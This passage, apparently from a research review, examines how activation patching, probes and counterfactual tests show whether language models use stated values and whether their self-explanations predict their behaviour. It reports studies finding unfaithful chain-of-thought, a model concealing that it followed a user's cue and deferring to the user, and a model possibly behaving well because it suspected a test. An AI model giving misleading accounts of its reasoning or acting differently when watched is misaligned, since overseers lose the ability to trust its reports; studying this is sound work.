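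That something might not be g. It could be half of g, the ball's final speed or the finished distance, and all of these lead to 63 when only g differs between the prompts. Changing the time as well separates most of them. Suppose the saved run has g = 14 and a fall of 2 seconds, and the patched run has g = 12 and 3 seconds:

| What the copied activations supply | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
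| Nothing that the model uses | 54 m |
| The value of g, 14 | 63 m |
| The time, 2 seconds | 24 m |
| The final speed, 28 m/s | 42 m |
| The finished distance | 28 m |

A patch can easily change something other than the value the tester meant to change. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. When they copied activations from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, successful patches made the model answer 3. The activations had supplied the information that the first number was larger, and the model then copied the first number from its own prompt. If they had supplied the value 60, the model would have answered 60. A tester who recorded only that the answer had changed from 10 could not have told these two cases apart.

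### A readable number may not be a used one

Before patching, researchers often look for a number with a probe, a simple formula that predicts the number from the network's activations. They fit the probe on many prompts. If it also works on new prompts, the activations contain information about the number, although the network may not use that information there.

Merin shows this with a question about places. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which requires identifying a country that the prompt never names. At the last word of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 onwards. But replacing all the activations at that word with those from a prompt about a city in another country did not change the answer at any layer tested up to layer 20. The same replacement at the city's name, in layers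 4 to 12, changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. The model therefore used the information about the country at the city's name and did not use what the readout found at the last word.

A probe can also output a result that the model never computed. Merin varied tokens in a prompt and found that each one left a trace at the last position, including an irrelevant number and the name of a colour. If 12 and 3 both leave traces there, a flexible enough probe could calculate 54 from them even if the model hadn't.

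A probe's failure to find a number is also weak evidence that the number is absent from the activations. Merin made sets of ten prompts that differed in a single digit, so any difference between their activations at the last position had to come from that digit. A probe that compared the prompts within each set identified the digit with an average accuracy of 79% to 88% in three models. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, was only 12% to 27% accurate across the four models tested, where guessing gives 10%. Training it on 45,000 questions raised its best score to 52%.

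Several other experiments have found that a probe can read information inside a model that doesn't reach its output. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value in 74% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave Gemma-2-9B a bracket-matching task. Their probe read the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy, while the model got none of the problems right. However, the probe may have been reading that number from the text, because the worked reasoning apparently stated it at each step, since one of their edits was to make it wrong.

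*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined the features used by a probe that detects whether a statement is true. Suppressing the features that both the probe and the model used flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Suppressing an equal number that only the probe used flipped 6%, and suppressing random features flipped 1%. So a probe's weights don't show which parts of the activations affect the model's outputs, and finding out requires an intervention.

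### The digits of a four-digit sum

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, were early to combine the two methods for numbers. They gave Mistral-7B and two LLaMA-2 models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number. The probes' predictions followed the true values closely, but fewer than half were within 1% of them. In LLaMA-2-7B, probes could read the first number at every later position in the prompt.

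They then patched Mistral-7B on four-digit sums, which it could mostly do. They ran each sum with the first number replaced by 9999, saved the activations, and copied them into the run on the original sum. These are the results of patching 5678 + 1234 at layer 8:

| Digits patched | Model's answer | Sum that has this answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| 5 becomes 9 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
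| 6 becomes 9 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 becomes 9 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| 8 becomes 9 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |
| All four | 11233 | 9999 + 1234 |

Every answer exactly matches the prediction for a change to the patched digits. The third row from the bottom is the most informative. Probes can read the number so far, 567, from the activations at the 7. If the model had used that running value, the patch would have replaced 567 with 999, and the answer would have been 9998 + 1234 = 11232. The model answered 6932, so at that position it used the single digit rather than the running value.

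Patching the words between and after the numbers had almost no effect, except at the last token, although the first number was readable at these positions. Zhu and colleagues describe the values there as memorised rather than used. Before layer 14, patching the digits had an effect and patching the last token had almost none. After layer 20, the reverse was true. This suggests that the model moves the digits' information to the last token between these layers and computes the sum there.

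Their summary measure is weaker than the table. With o for the original answer, o′ for the answer to the sum with 9999 and o* for the patched answer, they scored each patch as

E = |o* − o| / |o′ − o|

This score measures the size of the change in the answer but not its direction. A patched answer of 2591 would score 1, the same as the predicted 11233, because both differ from 6912 by 4321.

Their last experiment has the same problem. They pushed the activations at the last token, and at each new token the model wrote, in the direction their probe associated with larger results. Pushing layers 14 to 19 produced a larger answer 73% of the time, well above the baseline. But any larger number counted as a success, and for 2936 + 3519 the answer went from 6455 to 12515. This shows that the direction influences the result, but not that the model reads the result from it as precisely as it reads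 the digits.

### When the model works out an intermediate value

Patching can also help determine whether a model uses the number it wrote or works it out again, a question that editing the written reasoning left open. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Worked examples in the prompt led the models to restate each equation and write "B = 5" and "A = 1 + 5" before giving the final answer, 6.

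Kudo and colleagues first used probes to look for A and B in nine models. Before the reasoning began, the best probes read B with an accuracy of 29% to 67%, depending on the model, and A with 18% to 26%. During the reasoning, both rose above 93% in every model, with B becoming readable before A. They took this as a sign that the models work out the values while writing. But probes can do badly on information that is present, so the low accuracies before the reasoning don't settle whether the models had already worked out the values.

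The patching experiments are better evidence. They kept the written text fixed, copied in activations from a different problem for one equation and four layers at a time, and had Qwen2.5-7B produce a single number. When the model had to write the 5 in "B = 5", patching the restated "B = 2 + 3" just before it changed the number, but patching the same equation in the original problem had almost no effect. When it had to write the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", patching "B = 5" changed the number, but patching the restated "B = 2 + 3" did not. If the model had added 2 and 3 again at that point, patching the restated equation should have changed the number, so it seems to have used the 5 it had already written.

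Kudo and colleagues' measure of success can miss an effect on the final answer. Suppose the patched run is on A = 2 + B with B = 4, which gives 6, and the copied activations come from A = 1 + B with B = 6, which gives 7. Only an answer of 7 counts as a success, so a patch that transfers B alone, which should give 2 + 6 = 8, counts as a failure even though the model used the copied value. They also report how often the answer stays the same, which a tester needs to know to catch such cases.

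Merin retested their claim on Qwen2.5-7B, mostly on problems that the model answered without written reasoning. The problems were paired so that both had the same answer but different intermediate values. For example, 3 + B with B = 4 and 2 + B with B = 5 both give 7. If the model carries B forward as a separate number, copying the second problem's activations into the first should give 3 + 5 = 8, which is the answer to neither problem.

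Merin replaced the activations at all five positions between the equation for B and the token just before the answer, in every layer at once, which left few other places where the model could carry B's value forward. The predicted answer appeared in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Patching one of the numbers in B's equation in the same way produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs, so the method could detect a value that the model used. The model evidently doesn't work out B at its equation and then pass that value along on its own, which agrees with Kudo and colleagues.

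If both problems in a pair have the same answer, the patch can't show whether the model carries the finished answer forward, because it only replaces, say, 7 with 7. So Merin also used pairs with different answers, and in those the patched model gave the other problem's answer 8% of the time. A follow-up analysis traced most of these cases to the "=" right before the answer. Merin's tests couldn't determine whether the model holds B internally before it starts to write out its reasoning.

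### Text edits and patches on the same items

Earlier experiments had mostly used text edits and patches separately, on different tasks. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, September 2026) applied both to the same reasoning steps.

The task is a chain of lookups among invented names, so the model can't have learned the answers in training. A prompt might state that the guide of Tarvo is Grunkum and the guide of Grunkum is Feshil, along with some irrelevant facts, and then ask for the guide of the guide of Tarvo. The model has to write each name it finds as a numbered step and then give the answer. There were 50 problems for each length from two to six steps.

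For every step, they made a second version of the prompt with one fact changed, for example so that Tarvo's guide is Melko instead of Grunkum. The prompt also lists Melko's guide, say Dursh, so a model that uses Melko in place of Grunkum should answer Dursh. They could therefore predict a specific answer for every change.

For the text edit, they replaced Grunkum with Melko in the model's written step, deleted what followed and let the model continue. For the patch, they left the written name as Grunkum but replaced its activations at one layer with those from a run in which the model had written Melko. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, which solved 224 of the 250 problems in the required format:

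| Change | Model gives the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Edit the name in the written step | 88.2% |
| Patch the name in the written step, at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt and let the model write new steps | 83% |
| Patch the same activations in at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has given its answer | 0% |

The last three rows are controls. Patching the fact shows roughly how high a patch's success rate can go, patching a random position shows how often the predicted answer appears when the patch is in the wrong place, and patching after the answer is a check for errors in the procedure. A fourth control patched in a name from a different problem, and the model gave that name as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases.

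The patches worked in the early and middle layers but stopped working by layer 20 of 36, presumably because the later steps had already read the information they needed from the written name.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared the two methods case by case and found that text edits succeeded 11.4 percentage points more often. Only the text edit gave the predicted answer in 111 cases, and only the patch did in 14, a split that chance would almost never produce. Together with the success rates, these counts imply that both methods worked in about 640 cases and neither worked in 86.

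They conclude that text edits overstate how often the model uses a written step to produce its answer. But a failed patch doesn't prove that the model ignored the step. Patching the fact in the prompt failed in 17% of cases, although the model had no other source for that fact, so patches could also fail on some steps that the model uses.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane point out that the two changes also give the model different information. After a text edit, the step reads "Melko" and every layer processes that name. After a patch at layer 8, the text still reads "Grunkum", and the activations in the layers below still encode that name. The model can recover the original name from those layers when it processes later words. Where the two names had different numbers of tokens, the patch also covered only part of the name. Both differences make it harder for the patch to succeed.

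However, the 88.2% may be too low, because a model that reads "Melko" can compare it with the facts in the prompt and correct it. The first rate measures how often the answer follows the written name, and the second measures how often it follows the activations at one layer when the written name disagrees with them.

The gap was largest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points for two steps and 6.6 for six. Patches worked 75% to 79% of the time at every length, so the gap was larger on short problems because text edits worked better on them. Text edits must have worked about 95% to 99% of the time on two-step problems and 82% to 86% on six-step ones.

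The last step may be the reason, because the written name is already the answer there and the model only has to copy it. That step makes up half of a two-step problem but only a sixth of a six-step problem. If the model copies partly from the lower layers, which the patch doesn't change, text edits would have their biggest advantage on short problems. Separate results for the last step would show whether this is right.

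The smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the patch in 54.8% of cases, and the matched gap was 9.9 points. That rate fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones, so the model's written steps seemed to matter less as problems got harder. Jia and Mu's text edits had suggested the opposite for school mathematics and arithmetic. Only 120 of the smaller model's 250 runs were usable, so its results are less certain.

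### From names to numbers

These results are limited evidence about numbers because they come from a lookup task. A model can find the guide of Melko by copying a name from the prompt, but to halve 14 it has to produce a number that may not appear there. The model also has no remembered value for an invented name that could interfere with the stated one. The task can't reveal blending, because no name lies halfway between Grunkum and Melko. Numbers can also be spread over several tokens, as in Zhu and colleagues' sums, so a patch may change one digit and leave the others.

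An attempt to patch the carries in written addition was less successful. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) paired problems so that a column received a carry in one but not in the other. The experimenters copied the activations at the text just before that column from one run into the other. The patched model preferred the digit that the other carry would give in 42.2% of cases, and it never produced the complete predicted answer. The test used only 15 pairs of natural problems and failed its own checks, and patching at layers 27 and 28 may have been too late if the model had already read the carry by then. The result therefore doesn't show that the model ignores carries, only that a 77% success rate with names can't be assumed for arithmetic.

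### Influence without a new answer

An edit inside the network, like a change to the prompt, can shift a model's probabilities without changing its answer. In November 2026, Huang and Liu studied this in *When Every Choice Is Correct* by asking Qwen3-4B for any number from 1 to 30. The model usually chose 17.

They slightly raised the activation of one neuron, a single unit in the network, just before the model wrote its number. The model still wrote 1 as the first digit, and they measured the odds of 7 against 5 as the second. With three wordings of the request, the results were:

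| Wording | Odds of 7 over 5 before | Odds after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." | 1.5 to 1 | 0.97 to 1 | 17 becomes 15 |
| "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive." | 56,000 to 1 | 39,000 to 1 | Stays 17 |
| A third wording, from a later test | 350 to 1 | 230 to 1 | Stays 17 |

The edit cut the odds by 30% to 34% for all three wordings, and its effect was 5% stronger for the second. The answer changed only for the first wording, where 17 and 15 were nearly tied before the edit. If a tester had recorded only the answers, the neuron would have seemed to matter only for that wording.

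The first wording was also very unusual. Huang and Liu chose it because it was the only one of 199 measured conditions in which the model's top answer changed. So the experiment shows that an internal edit can change the number, but not that it often does.

A tester should report both the answer and the change in the odds, because either alone can mislead. For example, the edit that changed the answer from 17 to 15 also raised the odds of 17 over 23, because the probability of 23, already tiny, fell by a larger proportion than that of 17. If the tester had compared 17 only with 23, the edit would have seemed to make 17 more likely.

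### Interactions and backup routes

A patch changes one part of a network while the rest still works from the original prompt, so the patch's effect can depend on the other parts. Suppose two routes both carry g to the end of the calculation, and the model combines them in one of three ways. The tester patches only the first route, once by copying 14 into the run with 12 and once by copying 12 into the run with 14.

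| The model uses | Answer moves when 14 goes into the run with 12 | Answer moves when 12 goes into the run with 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The larger of the two values | 9 m | 0 m |
| The smaller of the two values | 0 m | 9 m |
| Their average | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |

In the first two rows, the same route looks decisive in one direction and irrelevant in the other. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the difference between the two directions is an interaction between the patched part and everything that bypasses it. With Y for the output, it is

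interaction = Y(14, 14) − Y(14, 12) − Y(12, 14) + Y(12, 12),

where the first number is the value in the patched route and the second is the value in the rest of the network. For the model that uses the larger value, this is 63 − 63 − 63 + 54 = −9 m. For the one that takes the average, it is 63 − 58.5 − 58.5 + 54 = 0.

The interaction can be nearly as large as the effect itself. One of the main heads GPT-2 uses to finish a sentence with the right name scored 2.58 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored it in a run on an altered prompt, but only 0.29 when they disrupted it in a run on the original. Researchers more often rank components by disrupting them, but this method ranked four backup heads between 15th and 128th, while restoring ranked them between 4th and 12th.

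The problem is smaller when the prompts are similar. When the prompts differed only in whether a word was singular or plural, the two directions ranked GPT-2's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. When the prompts differed more, the correlation was about 0.51. The changed-value test should therefore be less affected, since its prompts differ in only one number. The problem can still occur, because the interaction also depends on how abruptly the later layers respond, and changing one digit can trigger a carry.

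Later layers can also process similar changes differently. In their example, Huang and Liu replaced the output of either one attention head or the other 31 heads in the same layer. Both replacements made nearly the same immediate contribution to the choice between 7 and 5, so measuring only direct contributions would have missed that the single head's final effect was about four and a half times as large. This difference almost disappeared when Huang and Liu held the outputs of two later blocks fixed.

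Patching one place at a time is especially likely to miss a backup. Zhu and colleagues had to edit several consecutive layers to change Mistral's sums reliably, and they suggest that later layers may undo a smaller edit. Merin replaced five positions in every layer at once. This is a more thorough check, but it changes too much of the network to show which part carried the value.

### Activations that no prompt produces

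A patched network may be in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, because some of its activations come from one prompt and the rest from another. Pushing activations along a chosen direction can take them further from normal. When Zhu and colleagues did this in the first six layers of Mistral-7B, the model answered 2936 + 3519 with a string of meaningless letters. This kind of failure is easy to spot, but it is hard to tell when an edited model has produced a sensible number through an abnormal computation.

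Huang and Liu tested how much their neuron contributes to normal differences between prompts. When they asked for a number from 1 to 40 and set the neuron's activation to zero, the share of 17s rose from 2% to 77%. They then used activations that occur naturally, copying them between prompts that simply asked for a number and prompts that asked for a uniformly random one. This scored 0.009 on a scale where 1 means the patched model's choices fully match those of the other prompt. Changing the neuron can strongly control the answer, but the neuron alone explains very little of why the two prompts lead to different answers.

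The same could happen with g. Pushing the activations far enough along a direction might change the answer from 54 to 63, even if the model never uses that direction to distinguish 12 from 14. Copying activations from a real run with 14 is safer than making up a push, because the copied values at least occur with some prompt.

### Choosing what to compare a patch with

Almost any large enough disturbance changes a model's output, so a patch needs a control that disturbs the network as much without supplying the value being tested. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses a good set of controls for sums. The experiment takes a problem that the model solves in one format, such as symbols, but fails in another, such as words, and copies the activations of selected neurons from the successful run into the failed one. One control copies them from a problem with different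 numbers, and another patches the same number of randomly chosen neurons. If activations from 6 + 8 repaired a failed 3 + 4 as often as activations from 3 + 4 did, the patch would not be supplying the sum.

Random controls can be too weak a test. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. The sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in the activations that recorded which option the expert had named, and tested whether the model used that direction when later explaining its choice. In the most promising case, the direction predicted the option very well, and editing the activations along it had a clearly larger effect than editing them along a random direction with matching geometry.

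A stricter control removed most of that advantage. Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and fitted another direction by the same procedure, so the new direction could not represent the option the expert had named. Edits of similar size along this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the apparent result therefore came from the fitting procedure rather than the identity of the option. The equivalent control for the ball would be to fit a direction for g on prompts with shuffled values of g, then subtract the effect of edits along it.

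The real and control edits also have to change the activations by the same amount. In a fourth model, one of Eftekharizadeh's measures passed the stricter control, but the two edits differed in size, which could explain the result. When an intervention fails its control, the tester has only failed to show that the model uses the value by that route, at that layer and edit strength. The model may still use the value through a part of the network that the tester didn't change.

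## Whether the model's own account predicts the result

A tester can also ask the model which number it used. Suppose it answers 54 m for the ball and adds, "I used the value of g in the prompt." The tester can't check that directly because the run is over, but can change g to 14 and run the model again. If the model's account is true, the answer should become 63 m.

Most explanations don't imply an exact number, so researchers have a person or another model predict how the original model will answer a changed question. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and its explanation. The explanation is useful if the predictions are more accurate with it than without it.

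*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of this test for explanations that language models write freely. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because bacon is pork, which people in a Muslim-majority country don't commonly eat. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly isn't hard to find. On yes-or-no questions, readers' inferences matched the models' answers about 80% of the time. Explanations that people found more convincing didn't help them predict the answers any better. The test didn't include readers who saw no explanations, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

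### A loan and a changed income

Suppose a model refuses a $20,000 loan to someone who earns $40,000 a year and gives the reason "The income is below $50,000." The model actually approves a loan whenever the applicant's annual income is at least 2.5 times the loan amount, so the cut-off is $50,000 for this loan but different for loans of other sizes.

One reader doesn't see the explanation and guesses that a higher income or a smaller loan will always be enough. The other applies the $50,000 rule.

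| Changed application | Guess without explanation | Guess with explanation | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income $45,000, loan $20,000 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Income $48,000, loan $20,000 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Income $55,000, loan $20,000 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Income $40,000, loan $15,000 | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Income $55,000, loan $25,000 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

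The explanation raises the score from two out of five to three out of five. It corrects two guesses and makes one correct guess wrong. If the tester had changed only the income, as in the first three rows, the score would have risen from one out of three to three out of three.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 changed cases

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for 18 models. It used 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income, employees who leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Each model made a yes-or-no judgement about one case in a pair and explained its judgement. Five other models then predicted its judgement of the other case, with and without seeing the explanation.

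The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the five loan applications, this is (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 33%. Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. These are some of the results:

| Model explained | Readers' accuracy without | Readers' accuracy with | Normalised gain |
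|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |

Some of the gain comes from correcting the readers' tendency to predict too many changes. When the model had kept its answer, readers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, and explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%. A list of plausible reasons for the first decision might have the same effect even if the model had made them up. The two strongest readers gained less, about 23% of their possible improvement, compared with 33% to 36% for the other three.

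To test whether any plausible explanation would help readers as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's own explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. The replacements produced 88% to 95% of the original gain, depending on the model family. So readers could have learned most of what helped them, such as which symptoms usually matter in heart disease, from another capable model's explanations. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. Llama 3's reasoning raised a reader's accuracy by 24 points when predicting Llama and by an average of 18 points when predicting other models.

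The remaining advantage of a model's own explanation was small but consistent, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited a mixture of pay, position, age and education. When the employee had more education and more time at the company, all five readers predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly from its explanation and wrongly from Claude's. But GPT-5.2 may give time at the company a lot of weight in every such case, so it could mention that factor by default, without any access to how it reached this particular decision.

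There were also some bad failures that the average doesn't show. Readers gained 43% on the diabetes cases but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma models made them less accurate. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five readers were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although some of the readers may have been wrong without them too.

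### How far to change the case

The choice of changed cases largely determines what the test measures. Mayne and colleagues argue that changing one feature at a time is too narrow, because a model may combine features in ways that a single change doesn't reveal. The loan example has this problem.

An explanation is also hard to test with a question that is very different from the original. Suppose a model gives the explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader has to know what weight the model would give for the bill. A wrong prediction might come from not knowing that weight rather than from a bad explanation.

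Mayne and colleagues therefore used real records that differed from the original in at most two features. When they tried limits of one, three and five features with one model, the gain fell as the limit rose, so normalised gains from tests with different limits are not comparable.

Their argument doesn't count against changing a single number to find out whether the model uses it. Changing income and loan size together can't show which one moved the decision, but it does show whether the model's account of how they work together is right. A tester who wants to check an explanation therefore needs to change the numbers both separately and together.

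The choice of questions also mattered with human readers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that had been changed in one of seven ways. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +6 points, depending on the kind of change. Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which is well within chance. Yet the readers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Model readers in the same project gained about 15 or 30 points, depending on their strength, so a gain for model readers is poor evidence that people would benefit.

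### Naming the number that would flip the decision

The refused applicant would most naturally ask what income would have been enough. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models questions like this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. In one task, a model judged from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, then had to change those details so that it would give the opposite answer. The researchers had already run the model on every combination of age and education, so they knew exactly where its answer changed.

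When the models were given no further instructions, their changes flipped the judgement 97% of the time on the income task, but were often far larger than necessary. On a similar house-price task, OpenAI's o3 had to change the details of cheaper houses so that it would judge them to be worth more than $1.5 million, and in 46% of cases it chose the largest house the data allowed. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little, and only 36% of their changes on the income task flipped the judgement. Across all three tasks, they found the smallest sufficient change about 15% of the time.

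In the loan example, the first kind of answer is "I would have approved an income of $500,000", which is true but of little use. The second is "I would have approved an income of $42,000", which is false and could lead the applicant to reapply and be rejected again.

Unstable judgements don't explain the failures. When the experimenters asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings, 91% of its unsuccessful changes failed under every wording.

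These results are compatible with the gains reported in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The cases in that paper gave numbers as broad ranges, such as an age between 40 and 50, and the reader had to predict only yes or no. Knowing which features matter helps a lot with that, even without an accurate cut-off from the model. A model's account is therefore better evidence of which number it uses than of how much that number would have to change to change the result.

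### Swapping the two items in a comparison

Some changes to a question leave the facts the same. If a model answers yes to "Is X south of Y?", it should answer no to "Is Y south of X?", and its reasoning about the first question should lead a reader to expect that. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs of plainly worded questions, without the planted hints that earlier experiments had used.

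One question was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. The experimenters then swapped the two places in the question, so the same reasoning should have led to yes. But the model wrote that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents, and answered no again. In 200 runs of each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

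Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that whole group of questions leaned towards yes or towards no.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

By this standard, the rate ranged from 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short period of extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Ambiguous questions can also produce contradictions, and an earlier version with less filtering gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%.

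Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often lean towards an answer first and then write reasons for it. Another possibility is that the order of the items affects which facts a model recalls. In a typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs were ones in which the model changed the facts but not the argument, such as by giving two different release dates for one film. Different recall could explain those pairs, but not the 18% in which the model kept the facts and changed the argument, as Gemini did with the river.

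The swap would also work for the question about the ball. A tester could ask whether it falls further in 3 seconds where g is 12 than where g is 14, and then reverse the order. A model that compares the two values should answer no and then yes. One that leans towards no would answer no both times, whatever reasoning it gives about gravity.

### Training models to give predictive reasoning

If a reader's predictions can measure an explanation, they can also serve as a training signal. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an accurate self-description is one kind of consistency between a model's outputs, and that developers should train for it directly. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this in repeated rounds:

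1. They make pairs of questions, an original and a changed version.
2. The model answers both, and they keep its reasoning on the original.
3. A second model reads that reasoning and predicts the answer to the changed question.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the reader gets it right, with up to ten attempts.
5. They train the model towards the reasoning that worked and away from the reasoning that failed.

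In one version, the original question includes a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the changed question leaves it out. The reader has to tell whether the cue made the difference. The score is

√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised)

so a reader that detects 64% of the influenced answers and never raises a false alarm scores 80%. On four sets of questions, training raised the score for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by 31 to 48 points.

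One question was whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut, and the user suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with the user without giving the suggestion as a reason. Afterwards, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate but still gave the user's answer, saying it would adjust its response "to align with your perspective". The training rewards a model for admitting that it relied on a cue, not for ignoring the cue.

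The second version used more general changes, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The readers improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets, a reader that saw the answers without the reasoning also improved, which suggests the model's answers had become more predictable but its reasoning had not become more informative. The readers did not improve on a fifth set, which contained general exam questions.

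Cues against an option were also difficult. Training raised the score of another model, Qwen3-235B, from 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained separately on planted cues and general changes, and saw no transfer from one to the other.

A planted cue gives the model one obvious thing to report, and the rewriting step had the model state the cue's influence. Describing a general change requires a rule that also holds for questions the model hasn't seen. Training on one didn't help with the other, so we can't assume that a model trained on professors' opinions would correctly report whether it had used a stated value of g or a remembered one.

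In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got broader transfer from more varied training data. They looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B gave 2 to 9 as the range of random numbers a piece of code produced, when the correct range was 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 runs when the code called its inputs "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when it called them "a" and "b".

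They then trained two models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both did better on new conversations, on prompts from a different source, and on planted hints, which they hadn't seen in training. Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

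Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and gave a second model the same training, and the second predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did find a small advantage for a model's own explanations, but the outsiders in that study had no training on the other model's behaviour. Both results would make sense if a model's account reflects general habits that an outsider can learn from enough examples.

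### Predicting without describing the mechanism

An explanation can predict a model's decisions without describing how the model reached them. Suppose the loan model's decisions depend on the applicant's postcode and not on income. If richer applicants live in certain postcodes, the explanation "the income is too low" will still predict most decisions on real applications. The error shows up only when the income changes and the postcode stays the same, or the reverse. Taking the changed cases from real records keeps them plausible, but features that are correlated in life are also correlated in those records.

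A false explanation of one answer can correctly predict the next when a true explanation would not. As before, a model may recall 54 m when g is 12 but calculate 63 m when g is 14. If it explains the first answer by saying "I used the g in the prompt", the explanation is false but correctly predicts the second answer. The true explanation, "I remembered the answer", would lead a reader to expect 54 m again. Arcuschin and colleagues describe consistency across related prompts as necessary, though not sufficient, for reasoning that matches the internal computation, but this example suggests that it isn't strictly necessary.

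The main reply, which Friedman and Duede give in defence of behavioural testing, is that people often need a prediction. The loan applicant wants to know what would get the loan approved, and a doctor may want to know whether a lower blood pressure would change a diagnosis. A description of the mechanism may not help them predict this. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, but no person could use it to predict an answer. Karvonen and colleagues gave a reader three tools for interpreting activations, and none improved its predictions beyond what it could infer from the conversation alone. They excluded activation patching because it would have come close to running the changed prompt.

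This reply works best when someone can check the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this. A tester may not be able to remove only that suspicion by changing a word in the prompt. A user who wants to know whether the suspicion mattered is asking about the mechanism, and the model's record of predictions about loans and donuts is only indirect evidence that its account is right.

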